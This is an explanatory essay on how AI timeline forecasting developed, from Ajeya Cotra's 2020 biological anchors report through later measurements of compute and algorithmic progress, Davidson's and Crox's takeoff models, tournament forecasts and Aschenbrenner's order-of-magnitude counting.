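# From Compute Anchors to Capability Trends: How AI Timeline Forecasting Changed After 2023

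## The 2020 forecast from biological anchors

AI timeline forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or influence. They usually give probabilities by year, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, because a single date would hide their uncertainty. They must first choose a milestone, and many use *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Because this definition depends only on AI's effects, a system need not resemble a human mind to qualify, and passing every human exam would not be enough if the economy stayed the same.

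People were forecasting AI by comparing computers with brains before modern machine learning. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that about ten trillion operations per second would match a human brain, and he expected supercomputers to offer human-like performance by 2010. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to forecast human-level AI in 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published forecasts around 2010 that centred on the later 2020s, based in large part on the growth of computing power. Moravec and Kurzweil mainly compared the speeds at which computers and brains run. But a machine-learning system also has to learn, which takes far more computation than running it. According to *Bio Anchors*, an account of the later debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky blamed Moravec's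 error on this omission.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative model, using the human brain and its evolution as reference points. She then projected when an AI developer could afford that much computation. She released the work as a draft of more than 200 pages. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the particular numbers "very much in flux" and said that most of her effort had gone into the structure.

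### What the model calculates

Cotra counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP, more than any other training run of 2019. Forecasters compare such large numbers in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten, so 10²⁷ FLOP is four OOM more than 10²³ FLOP.

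Cotra first estimates how much computation, in FLOP, it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Her estimate is a probability distribution that spans nearly twenty orders of magnitude. She then lowers the requirement each year to account for better algorithms. Separately, she projects the largest training run anyone could afford each year, based on the price of computation and the willingness to spend. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that falls below the largest affordable run that year.

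Later forecasters often combine hardware and algorithmic progress into *effective compute*, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP using 2020 methods. Its effective compute in 2020 terms is 10²⁷ FLOP, with algorithms contributing one OOM. Cotra instead lowers the compute requirement as algorithms improve, which is mathematically equivalent.

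In Cotra's report, "transformative model" has a narrower meaning than TAI. According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, she means one trained model, many copies of which would together have an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. The model should speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. She pictures either a system that could take over a wide range of jobs or an automated scientist that could do the hardest parts of research and engineering.

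### Horizon length

For four of her six anchors Cotra derives the requirement from one formula:

**Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)**

F is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that amount is three or four words of text. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she multiplies this by 10 because human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones, which gives F ≈ 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The term in brackets is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs, with K and α fitted to existing systems. Cotra's central value for α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly six times the data.

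H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that one data point must contain to show whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon might be the length of the sentence. If a model spends subjective years writing a novel and gets feedback only at the end, its horizon is years. H multiplies the other terms, so a horizon a thousand times longer raises the requirement by three orders of magnitude.

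Cotra shows the effect with a modest task, learning to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size that uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With K at 1,700, the training run takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, it would cost $200 million. If a horizon of one second were enough, it would cost less than $60,000.

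In 2020, estimating the horizon a transformative model would need was close to guesswork, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 played for about 7,000 subjective years, whereas professional players train for a few. A model that could take over arbitrary jobs would have to pick up new skills about as fast as people do. Cotra doubts that researchers could write such a learning algorithm by hand. She expects them to rely on *meta-learning*, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. Natural selection, which received feedback about once a generation, seems to have produced this ability in animals. If training needs feedback on a similar timescale, each data point would last months or years.

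The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. Supervisors can reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, as adults praise children for doing homework, so training need not wait for those results. Developers can train a model on short reasoning steps and chain the steps together. Some skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. The Dota system beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, far less than a whole game, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

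A real training run would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra tries a simple rule in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. With *q* at 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes. With *q* at 0.2, it is 4.4 subjective years, about five OOM longer. Nobody had measured *q*, and the report does not establish its value.

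So she splits the possibilities into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale:

- short, from 1 second to about 17 minutes (median 32 seconds);
- medium, from 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks (median 8.8 hours);
- long, from 1.7 weeks to 32 years (median about one year).

The medians are a factor of 1,000 apart, and the compute requirement rises by three to four orders of magnitude from each band to the next.

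Cotra's horizon length differs from the *time horizon* that many later forecasts rely on. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a stated reliability. Evaluators measure time horizons on finished systems, whereas horizon length is an assumption about training.

### The six anchors and their weights

A biological anchor is an estimate, based on a biological quantity, of the compute needed to train transformative AI. Cotra uses six anchors and gives each a wide distribution and a weight. The weight is her probability that the true minimum requirement is close to that anchor's estimate.

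| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | ~10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain's computing speed, horizon of seconds to minutes | ~10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's computing speed, parameter count from the genome | ~3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain's computing speed, horizon of hours to days | ~3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
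| Long-horizon neural network | Brain's computing speed, horizon of weeks to years | ~10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | ~10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement above every anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The three neural network anchors together receive 65% of the weight and differ only in their horizon. Cotra sets F at 10¹⁶ and assumes that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as the largest networks of 2020. That gives around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the human brain.

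The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs in a billion seconds (32 years). At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra puts the median requirement three orders of magnitude higher because AI systems at the time learned much less efficiently than children do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about a hundred human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar had played for some 10,000 lifetimes.

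She still thought the adjusted figure was too low, mainly for economic reasons. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. If a few orders of magnitude more compute were enough for transformative AI, some wealthy company would probably have paid for it already, or would at least be earning a lot from precursor models. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

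The genome anchor starts from the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes of information. Evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains, and AI researchers could perhaps do the same. Cotra assumes a model that computes as fast as a brain but has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, with a horizon of one to 32 years.

Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design a genome-like model, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with one to a hundred in an ordinary network. Another objection is that the mouse genome is about as large as the human one. If the anchor were right, a mouse-sized model that learns video games quickly should have cost only a couple of million dollars to train, and researchers had not produced one. She still gives the anchor 10% of the weight because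 it may indicate how much of a network's training data has to be long-horizon, even if nobody builds a genome-like model.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates that nervous systems have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds they have existed. She takes the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform some 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumes a population of 10²¹ at any time, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second. She says she did not investigate these inputs closely.

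Cotra's weights rest on judgement, and she reaches them partly by subtraction. She treats the long-horizon network as the naive default because it assumes a model about ten times the size of the brain, trained without shortcuts. She estimates an 80% chance that a training run of that size or smaller would suffice. She assigns 5%, 20%, 10% and 30% to the anchors that require less compute, which leaves 15% for the long-horizon network. Her estimate rises to 90% for a run the size of the evolution anchor or smaller, which gives that anchor 10% and leaves 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

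She thought 25% was defensible for that last case but saw no good argument for 50% or more. Machine learning had already matched some abilities that natural selection developed over ages, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation. At the rates she estimated for evolution, it performed more computation in one second than all of AlphaStar's training used. Evolution was also a wasteful search, because population sizes depended on ecology rather than on what the search required, and chance often decided which animals reproduced.

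### From a requirement to a year

Cotra turns the distribution into dates with three projections that run from 2025 to 2100. First, better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it has fallen by two to five OOM. For the long-horizon anchor, the median drops from 10³⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP by the end of the century. Second, the price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by about six OOM. Third, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest economy, which Cotra based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew faster than these rates in the years after the forecast.

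The report's template spreadsheet starts in 2025 with a largest run of $1 billion and a price of one dollar per 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the largest affordable run is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2050 the price has halved ten times, and a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. Assuming an American economy of about $21 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year, the ceiling in 2050 is about $500 billion, which makes the largest affordable run about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

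Once algorithms have improved as far as Cotra allows, the medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is below the affordable amount of compute. The long-horizon median is still about fifty times too high. Because every anchor is a broad distribution, some of the probability on the anchors with higher medians falls below the affordable amount, and some on those with lower medians falls above it. The total probability by 2050 is about 47%, according to Epoch AI's summary of the results.

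The same summary puts the 10% point at 2031, the 50% point at 2052 and the probability by 2100 at about 78%. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the inputs supported, so some accounts of the report give 2050 and others a slightly later year. In Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, where she moved her median earlier, she again gave "~2050" as the report's result, with roughly a 15% chance of TAI by 2036.

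Alongside this best guess she ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a later examination of several such forecasts, collects the figures from the final part of her report:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability of TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

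(The 18% and the 15% for 2036 are both Cotra's. She gave the lower figure two years later and from a rounder statement of the result.)

The model's conservative and aggressive medians are half a century apart. Someone who accepts its structure can therefore still get very different dates, mainly by changing the horizon length and the weights that depend on it.

The model estimates when a developer could afford the training run, but the developer would still have to decide on the run, gather the data and build the training environments. Cotra thought that the model overstates the chances of TAI in the near term, because regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck could delay a run that was already affordable. She expected it to understate them in later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. The model also assumes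 that TAI will not arrive before 2100 if the compute requirement is above every anchor, which she describes as somewhat conservative. Her best-guess weights give this case a 10% probability, so the forecast for this century could never exceed 90%, however cheap computation became.

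## How fast effective compute grew, and what the forecasts assumed

Cotra's model turns a compute requirement into a date by assuming how fast developers close the gap, and there are now several years of data to check those assumptions against. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared the assumptions with figures from Epoch AI. It concluded that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and that it actually grew 10.7x. John Crox, whose 2025 update of Davidson's model was Alexander's main source, put expected growth at 2.5x a year and actual growth at about 12x.

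The table converts Cotra's doubling and halving times into yearly multiples. A quantity that doubles every two years, for instance, grows 1.4x a year.

| Input | Cotra's assumption from 2025 | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4x | about 2.5x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Length of training runs | left out | counted in physical compute |
| Physical compute of the largest run | 1.9x | 3.6x to 5x |
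| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x to 1.4x | about 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.3x to 2.6x | 10.7x to 12x |

The two measured totals are close, at about 11x a year for Alexander and 12x for Crox. Both put algorithmic progress at 3x a year. Alexander multiplies this by 3.6x for physical compute, while Crox reports 4x to 5x growth in physical compute and uses the lower end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models.

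The assumed totals, 2.5x from Crox and 3.6x from Alexander, are harder to reconcile. Crox took his figure from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, and Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 compound to nearly the same number. Alexander's figure does not follow from those rates. He also gives 3.6x as the measured growth of physical compute alone, so he may have used that number for the assumed total by mistake.

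He may instead have averaged in the years before 2025, when Cotra expected much faster growth. To get from AlphaStar in 2019 to her largest affordable run for 2025, physical compute would have had to grow about 4x a year. That is roughly what happened, since the largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The slow growth in her model begins in 2025. Alexander calls Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending and on the price of computation. That is fair for the mid-2020s but generous for the decades after, because spending rises about fivefold in five years at 1.4x a year and about a hundredfold at 2.5x. Spending growth has not slowed yet. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which run to the third quarter of 2026, show compute spending growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, though these are company totals, not the cost of single training runs.

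A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose the largest run of 2020 used 10²³ FLOP and transformative AI needs 10³⁵ with 2020 methods, a gap of 12 OOM. The time to close it is the gap divided by the number of OOM gained each year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the growth rate:

- at 3.6x a year, 12 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 22 years, or about 2042;
- at 10.7x a year, 12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years, or about 2032.

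At Crox's 2.5x it takes 30 years, which lands on 2050, Cotra's own median.

Constant growth is a simplification, because Cotra's spending and price trends both level off. She also limits the total gain from algorithms to two to five orders of magnitude, but the measured rate of 3x a year gives 5.7 over 12 years. Adopting that rate therefore also means dropping her limit.

### Where the algorithmic estimate came from

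Among the separate inputs, the gap is largest for algorithmic progress, and Cotra's figure for it comes mainly from one paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper measured how much computation it takes to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that set off much of the later interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each reached that accuracy, and counted the FLOP. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months over seven years, a gain of 1.7x a year.

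The factor of 44 depends on choices in the method. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the learning rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold. The choice of task mattered more. In machine translation, the same method gave a 61-fold gain in three years, with the compute required halving every six months.

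Hernandez and Brown thought 44x was probably too low an estimate of progress on image classification. Their method measures progress only from AlexNet onward, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Matching AlexNet's performance by scaling up an older system could have taken vastly more computation.

Cotra adjusted in the other direction, lengthening the halving time from 16 months to between two and three and a half years. One reason was that ImageNet is a narrow task with a clear score that large groups of researchers can work on directly. Nobody can do this for a transformative model, because none exists, so any gains have to carry over from other tasks. She also thought that such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that she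 had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the ImageNet figure itself explains the rest. If she had kept the 16 months, her rate would have been 1.7x a year instead of about 1.3x, still far below 3x. The translation result in the same paper was much closer to what researchers later measured for language models.

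Alexander attributes the difference to task difficulty. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the large savings, while the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. If he is right, Cotra's concern about narrow tasks was reasonable, but she was wrong about the direction of the bias.

### Later estimates and how much they disagree

The "3x a year" in both Alexander's and Crox's totals goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They fitted a *scaling law*, a formula in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters and data, and added terms that let the same parameters and data give a lower error each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about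 every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is equivalent to a 2.8x gain per year (about 1.8x to 5x). The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving with a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x derived from falling prices for open models. But studies that use newer models and broader tests give higher and much less certain figures.

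In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability is C = k log F + b, where F is its training compute and b represents the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is about 6 per year.

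The weak point is k, which measures how much capability increases with compute when nothing else changes. Measuring it requires a family of models with the same recipe and different sizes, and the team had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The estimate was 4x a year using LLaMA 2 and 20x using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range was 1x to 50x.

Two still higher estimates include post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model, often by rewarding good answers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute at each date, then fits a line through those models. For 2023 to 2025, the median slope gives 16x a year, and an average using openly subjective weights gives 60x. The post forecasts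 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. It measures *catch-up* progress, the compute saved by developers who repeat what others have already done, which can be faster than progress at the frontier.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on both of the earlier Epoch papers, gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The error bars in the studies he reviews run from 1.1x to 300x. He also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism of his 2024 estimate. The fitted formula falsely treats every developer at a given date as equally skilled, so the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

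Some evidence points towards much slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of a gain reported in 2024, that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small language model one at a time and measured the extra compute it needed. Most innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Together they reduced it by 7.9x, including the gain from replacing an older type of network called the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind current language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x.

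The team then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, and its advantage grew with scale. By extrapolating this advantage to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for an efficiency gain of 3,360x. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data contributed 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

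This matters for the forecasts because multiplying 3.6x by 3x to get growth in effective compute treats the two factors as independent. If most algorithmic gains appear only when developers also use more compute, slower growth in physical compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The evidence for this is seriously limited, though, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusion relies on extending the trend to 10²³. Epoch AI's Ho also argues that better training data explains much of the gain, partly because models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that algorithms improve only about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed. The total could still be much larger if most of the gain comes from better data.

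The evidence allows little more precision than saying that effective compute grew severalfold each year. Two years after Cotra's model was released, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it as overconfident. It has a wide distribution for the compute requirement but uses single fixed values for variables such as algorithmic progress and the halving time of compute prices. Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats algorithmic progress as a range, with a central value of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775.

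In the 12-OOM example, the gap closes in about 8 years if physical compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithmic progress matches Ho's best guess of 10x. At the ends of his interval, 2x and 50x, it takes 14 years and 5 years, a range that a fixed value hides. Cotra did run conservative and aggressive versions, but Alexander notes that her model still gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the typical forecast in 2026. He thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, with distributions on these inputs, might have shown how much depended on algorithmic progress.

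### What tournament forecasters expected

Cotra's growth rates were not unusually low for their time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions. Some of the tournament's questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

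The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, both much slower than Cotra assumed. They were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years until 2030. However, their question was about ImageNet, and Cotra had deliberately assumed a slower rate than the ImageNet one.

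With these inputs, the model's median year for TAI moves from about 2050 to about 2090, and the probability by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%. The superforecasters' most aggressive answers give a median of 2065, and their most conservative ones give a median after 2100. Spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Many forecasters had started from the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier, and some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Cotra had started instead from what large companies could afford if they thought a transformative model was within reach.

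The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that a run had already passed that in 2023. The price of computation in 2023 was also already below their 90% interval for 2024. Cotra's price forecast was wrong too, though by less, and the $1 billion run she forecast for 2025 was still more than ten times Epoch's estimate for the most expensive run so far.

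Part of the gap exists because the questions differed. For example, tournament forecasters had to predict retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. The superforecasters also did not endorse the model. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year, was 3.75%, whereas the model gives about 35% with their inputs. Still, on the growth forecasts that can be checked so far, the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off than Cotra.

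### Davidson's takeoff model and Crox's update

Davidson's 2023 model keeps the compute requirement and rising supply of effective compute from Cotra's model, and adds the effect of AI on its own development. As effective compute rises, AI automates a growing share of tasks, which speeds up research on hardware and software. Cotra's model includes no such effect before a transformative model is affordable. In Davidson's model, investment also jumps when AI becomes visibly useful. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counts a task as automatable if organisations could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of adapting their work.

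The dates in Davidson's model depend largely on two quantities. The first is the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, which the default settings put at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The second is how much more effective compute full automation takes than slight automation. Davidson's central estimate is 2 orders of magnitude to go from 1% to 20% of tasks and another 4 to reach 100%. A smaller gap makes the change more abrupt, with AI going from marginal help to full automation within a few years. With the default settings, full automation arrives around 2040. Alexander gives medians of 2043 for Davidson and 2053 for Cotra.

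Crox first replaced the model's default growth rates. Those had effective compute growing 2.5x a year at the start, with growth in physical compute slowing to about 1.25x a year after 2029, when the model caps the share of the world's chips that developers can use for training. When he used Epoch AI's measurements instead, with some conservative choices, the forecast date of full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034.

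His second change was to estimate how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate. He chose 2.5%, within a range of 1% to 10%. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and kept the distance of 6 OOM between 1% and 100%, which lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios by hand, with growth slowing as costs rise. The aggressive scenario gives 2026, the central one 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one 2035. His headline date of about 2030 is the mean of the three.

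The growth rates come from data, though the algorithmic one is uncertain. The 2.5% is a judgement that Crox said was hard to ground in evidence. He pointed to interviews that Epoch AI held with AI researchers, and to tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents matched what human researchers achieved in about four hours on small research problems. Neither measures a share of research tasks. His figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is also partly guesswork, because when developers had not published a model's size, he inferred it from the price they charged.

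Alexander's summary leaves this step out. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, and he takes this as a sign that correcting compute growth and algorithmic progress alone would have made the 2020 forecast look prescient. In Crox's calculation, those corrections only bring the forecast to 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, based on what existing models could do.

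## Counting orders of magnitude from known models

Crox lowered the estimated compute requirement by asking how much AI research the models of late 2024 could already do. By then other forecasters had dropped the biological endpoint. They still measured progress in effective compute, but they started from models that people had used and tested and asked what the next few orders of magnitude would add.

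Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thinks it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI will be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, his standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) and describes how much more GPT-4 could do. He then projects that developers will add about as many orders of magnitude again by the end of 2027, and infers a similar improvement in capability.

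### Redoing the sum

| Component | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOM | 2 OOM very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOM | 1 to 3 OOM, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOM | 3 to 6 OOM, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

The physical compute figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates that GPT-2 was trained with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 with 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 with between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, GPT-4 used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, a slightly wider range than Aschenbrenner's 3,000 to 10,000.

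He uses a trend of half an OOM a year for algorithms, which would give 2 OOM over four years. He lowers the bottom of the range to 1 OOM because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and because OpenAI says it finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, which leaves about two years of progress to count. He also checks the estimate roughly against prices. GPT-4 launched at about the same price per word as GPT-3 had. Under the scaling rules most developers followed by then, each OOM of effective compute adds half an OOM of parameters, and the cost of running a model depends largely on its parameter count. If that cost stayed the same, better algorithms probably supplied about half of the increase in effective compute. He calls this calculation naive because some improvements make a model cheaper to run but not to train.

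His forecast for 2027 is higher than his own rates imply. Half an OOM a year from hardware and spending plus half an OOM a year from algorithms adds up to 4 OOM in four years, but his best guess is 5. With his best guess of 2 OOM from algorithms, physical compute would have to grow by 3 OOM, which means a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 removes most of the discrepancy, because that period is four and three-quarter years.

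The claim that the second jump will match the first is also weaker than the headline suggests. At 3 OOM, the low end of his range, the second jump would be smaller than the lowest estimate of the first. The first jump included a one-time gain of about 2 OOM in a single year, when OpenAI went from a modest experiment with GPT-2 to filling a data centre for GPT-3.

Growth has so far kept up with his count. At Alexander and Crox's rates of 10.7x to 12x a year, effective compute grows by 3.6 to 3.8 OOM from March 2023 to autumn 2026, and by about 5 OOM by the end of 2027. Those rates assume that algorithms improve 3x a year. Across Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress, the gain by the end of 2027 could be from 4 to almost 11 OOM, so the agreement is weak evidence that the count is right.

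Hardware is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, or 0.4 OOM. Developers can stay on Aschenbrenner's line for physical compute only if their largest runs take a growing share of the world's new chips or last longer. A new flagship model also doesn't always use more compute than the last one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

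Aschenbrenner expects the pace to last only until the early 2030s. By then, he argues, the largest clusters will cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, close to what companies or countries can afford. Chip designers will have made most of the gains from specialising chips for AI, and most of the people who could work on algorithms will already be doing so. He concludes that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. If developers pass through ten OOMs this decade and far fewer in the next, the most likely date for AGI is within this decade, but if it doesn't arrive by then, it could be a long way off. Cotra's model also spreads its uncertainty over OOMs, but it assumes that the supply of compute grows more slowly, so its probability is spread over many more years.

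### Can unhobbling be counted?

Aschenbrenner's sum leaves out *unhobbling*, his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step. He estimates that this is worth a more than 10x increase in effective compute on mathematics. Another is training on human ratings. OpenAI found that raters liked a small model trained this way as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. A third is scaffolding, software that has models plan, propose and criticise solutions in turn. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software engineering tasks, and one company's scaffolding raised this to between 14% and 23%.

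METR tested AI agents that all used the same GPT-4 base model. Their success rate was 5% before post-training, 20% for the version OpenAI released, and almost 40% a year later, with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. Pre-training compute was the same in all three cases, so a count that leaves out unhobbling would show no progress. Aschenbrenner says these gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute but are probably of similar magnitude.

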